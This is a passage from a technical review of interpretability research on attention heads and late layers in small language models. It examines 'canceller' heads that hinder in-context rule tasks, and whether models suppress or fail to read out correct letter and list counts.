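Other researchers have found heads that carry information about which task a prompt demonstrates. They average each head's output over many prompts that show the same task, such as giving antonyms. To choose the heads, they scramble the answers in the examples and check which heads' averages restore the right answer. They add those averages together to get a function vector. Inserting it into a prompt with no antonym examples can make the model give antonyms.

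In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026, not the Wang of the Mary-and-John study) found that some heads that carry a task hinder it. The experiments used Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt shows four pairs of numbers labelled A or B by a hidden rule, then a fifth pair for the model to label. For example, if A means a sum above 7, the pair 6 and 3 should get an A.

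The rules fall into two families. In the hierarchical family, the label depends on whether the first number is above 3, the second is above 3, the sum is above 7, or the two numbers are equal. In the modular family, it depends on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

Wang assigned roles in two stages for each model and family:

1. Direct logit attribution gave a shortlist of 20 to 30 heads, mostly ones whose contribution to the right label depended on the labels in the examples. This differs from the usual way of choosing function-vector heads, so the two sets may not match.
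2. Path patching tested each head on pairs of prompts with the same final numbers but different rules. A head became a writer if its direct effect supplied at least 5% of the change in the logit difference between the two prompts, and a canceller if it opposed the change by at least 5%. The effect also had to be statistically significant.

Wang then removed whole groups of heads, using 500 new prompts per setting. The first three columns of numbers show how zero ablation changed the logit difference between the right and wrong labels.

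| Setting | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Normal accuracy | Accuracy, cancellers zeroed | Accuracy, cancellers averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% | 61.4% | 62.0% |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% | 60.0% | 61.8% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% | 65.4% | 62.8% |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% | 59.0% | 58.4% |
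| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% | 58.2% | 56.4% |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% | 59.8% | 56.0% |

Zeroing the cancellers raised accuracy in all six settings, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The smallest gain was 12 more correct answers out of 500.

In the first setting, eight heads add about a quarter of a logit and the other six subtract slightly more, so the two groups almost exactly offset each other. A researcher who removed all 14 at once would see almost no change in the average logit difference and might conclude that they don't matter. Ranking heads by absolute effect doesn't solve the problem. Wang took the 20 largest effects in each setting. For the hierarchical rules, these included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. For the modular rules, they included 1 of the 13 cancellers and 16 of the 27 writers.

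The table also suggests that the cancellers aren't responding to the writers. In the first setting, removing the cancellers raises the logit difference by 0.29 with the writers in place and by 0.25 without them. In the other settings, the two figures differ by at most 0.08. Head 10.7, by contrast, loses most of its effect on the logit difference when the name movers are removed. The cancellers could still be copy suppressors if they respond to predictions from other heads or from MLPs.

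Heads with negative contributions might not be suppressors, since copying the wrong label from the examples would also reduce the logit difference. Wang looked most closely at head 11.4 in the 410M model, whose negative contribution comes almost entirely from the labels in the examples. Shuffling the information it read from different positions, while keeping its attention fixed, removed 82% of that contribution for the hierarchical rules and 52% for the modular ones. The head's effect therefore depends on what it reads, but this would be true of both copying and suppression. Measuring the logits of A and B separately would help distinguish the two.

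### How much accuracy the cancellers cost

The accuracy gains are harder to interpret than the changes in the logit difference. The models were barely better than a coin toss to begin with, and always giving the more common label might have beaten them. If the prompts draw numbers and rules evenly, that strategy would be right about 61% of the time for the hierarchical rules and 71% for the modular ones. Removing heads that happened to favour the rarer label would then raise accuracy without making the model better at following the rule.

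Mean ablation is a better test here because it keeps each head's average output, including any constant preference for one label. The gains are less even under this test, with accuracy rising by 2.0 to 7.4 points for the hierarchical rules but changing by +2.8, +1.8 and −0.2 points for the modular rules. Mean-ablating the writers also raised accuracy in all three modular settings, by 4.0 to 8.8 points, even though it reduced the average logit difference.

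Accuracy and the average logit difference can move in opposite directions because accuracy depends only on which label has the higher logit. If an ablation changes the logit differences on three prompts from −0.1, −0.1 and 3 to 0.1, 0.1 and 2, the average falls from 0.93 to 0.73, but the model gets all three right instead of one. A gain in accuracy on the modular rules is therefore weak evidence that the removed heads were working against the rule. The logit difference is more consistent, rising in all six settings when Wang removed the cancellers, with either kind of ablation.

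### A canceller that helps with antonyms

The roles carried over between the two families of rules. Wang removed the cancellers found with one family while testing the other, and the logit difference rose in all six cases. The roles did not always carry over to other tasks. On naming a country's capital, removing the 410M model's cancellers raised the right answer's logit by 0.14 for one group and 0.23 for the other. On giving antonyms, removing the hierarchical group lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56, so these heads had been helping, while removing the modular group made almost no difference.

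The three heads in the modular group, 11.4, 12.0 and 14.3, are also in the hierarchical group. Most of the help with antonyms must therefore involve the hierarchical group's other three heads, 10.8, 13.1 and 19.15, alone or in combination. Wang's example of a head that changes role is 11.4, and removing it alone lowers the logit by only 0.07.

This makes "negative head" a poor name for a permanent property of a head, unless it refers to what the head does rather than whether it helps. Head 10.7 has a fixed operation, which is to lower the model's predictions of the words it attends to. Nobody has yet identified a fixed operation for the cancellers. They could write the same output on every task, with different effects, or write different outputs on different tasks.

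### Counting letters

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) make the clearest claim that a model suppresses an answer it has already computed. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, they asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than guessing. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered 1, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its answers evenly.

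Yet linear probes could read the right count from the residual stream at the end of the word with over 80% accuracy in most layers. Using the logit lens, Datta and colleagues found that the last layers widened the gap in probability between the model's answer and the right one. In Qwen, the final layer's attention heads widened it by 9 percentage points and its MLP by 8. In Llama, the final MLP widened it by about 7.5 points. The researchers call these components negative circuits that suppress the right answer.

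A growing gap doesn't establish suppression, because the right answer can become more probable at the same time. If a layer raises "1" from 5% to 50% and the correct "2" from 5% to 30%, the gap grows from 0 to 20 points while the right answer becomes six times as probable. The researchers also averaged only over questions that the model got wrong. On those questions the chosen answer always finishes ahead of the right one, so if the two start out about equally improbable, the gap has to grow somewhere in the model. One late head in Qwen provides better evidence. Replacing its output on an altered question with its output on the original made the model favour the original's right answer less, by 10–15% of the normal difference between the two questions.

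A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the rest of the model can use it. The probes for Qwen were noticeably less accurate at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so some of the information about the count may never reach that position.

### Overwritten or never read

If late layers suppress a correct count, removing them should restore the right answer. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) tested this on a related task, counting how many times a word such as "apple" is repeated in a list. For ten repetitions, Llama 3.2 1B answers 8 and the 3B model answers 14. In each model, probes can recover the count from the residual stream, and a late MLP makes the wrong number rank highest.

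| Repetitions | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, normal answer | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1B, late MLP set to zero | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 3B, late MLP set to zero | 8 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| 3B, late MLP set to an average | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

In the 1B model, removing the MLP never corrected an answer. The leading number just before this MLP was 12 for every list of 8 to 15 words, so it was right only for the list of 12. The MLP replaced it with 8 there, but removing the MLP gave 16. The 3B results better support the idea of a late override. Both kinds of ablation moved the logit difference towards the right answer at every length. But the leading number before the MLP was 10 whether the list had 10, 11 or 12 words, so it was right for ten words partly by luck. The average that Venkatesh substituted came from lists of ten different words,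 for which this model answers 11. That may be why 11 appears twice in the last row.

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, gives a different explanation. In Pythia, Qwen3 and Mistral models, the directions that encode a count are almost at right angles to the unembedding vectors for the digits (cosine similarity at most 0.032). The count can therefore be easy for a probe to read and still have almost no effect on the logits, even if no component suppresses it.

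To test this, Garcia retrained only the unembedding vectors for the nine digits in Qwen3-8B. Accuracy in counting objects rose from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model had to choose among those digits, but was zero when it could generate any text. A small update to the attention layers gave 83.1% accuracy in free generation on a mix of counting and addition. This suggests that the count also fails to reach the right position in a usable form. The evidence is indirect, though, because training the attention layers may teach the model a new way to count instead of repairing the old one.

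*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) examined seven models and found that probes could still recover the true count in 85–96% of the cases where the model answered wrongly. The logit lens also showed the correct digit gaining probability in the middle layers and losing it later, which looks more like an override than a failure to read out the count. But the paper cautions that the unembedding may not use the same directions as the probe. Both problems could therefore occur together.

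For letter counting, the evidence that models fail to use the count is stronger than the evidence that they suppress the right answer. Late MLPs clearly help produce some of the wrong numbers, but they may do so by promoting a habitual answer such as 1. The results also come from fairly small models. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the leading models correctly counted the Rs in "strawberry", though small changes to the question could still cause mistakes.

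### Interference or a worthwhile cost

These harmful effects might be interference, where a head that serves one purpose disrupts another. They might also be a side effect of behavior that helps on ordinary text. Head 10.7, for example, slightly lowers GPT-2 Small's average loss and makes the model less overconfident. The two explanations are more compatible than they seem, because training weights each effect by how often it occurs.

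Suppose a head lowers the loss by 0.01 on ordinary text, about as much as head 10.7 does, but raises it by 0.2 on some unusual task. The head still lowers the average loss if that task makes up less than about 5% of the training text. Number pairs labelled by a hidden rule must be far rarer than that. Training would therefore do little to remove Wang's cancellers if they were even slightly useful elsewhere, and the antonym result shows that one group of them is. Similarly, Halawi and colleagues found that removing late layers sometimes improved accuracy even when all the example labels were right, which they take as a sign that the training objective and the classification task may not match.

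There is much less evidence for heads that are harmful in general. Nam and colleagues found almost none that interfered consistently even within a single task. Some suppressors are also among the most useful heads on a task, such as the ones Dahiya and Blondin found in Pythia that suppress the repeated name.

Still, McDougall and colleagues measured the benefit of head 10.7, and other components that lower a right answer may not share it. Removing the cancellers and measuring the loss on ordinary web text would test this directly. If the loss rose, the harm they do on the rule tasks would be a side effect of something useful; otherwise, interference would be the better description. The same test would show whether switching off heads to correct confident mistakes, as Ren and colleagues do for every input, does harm that multiple-choice questions don't reveal.
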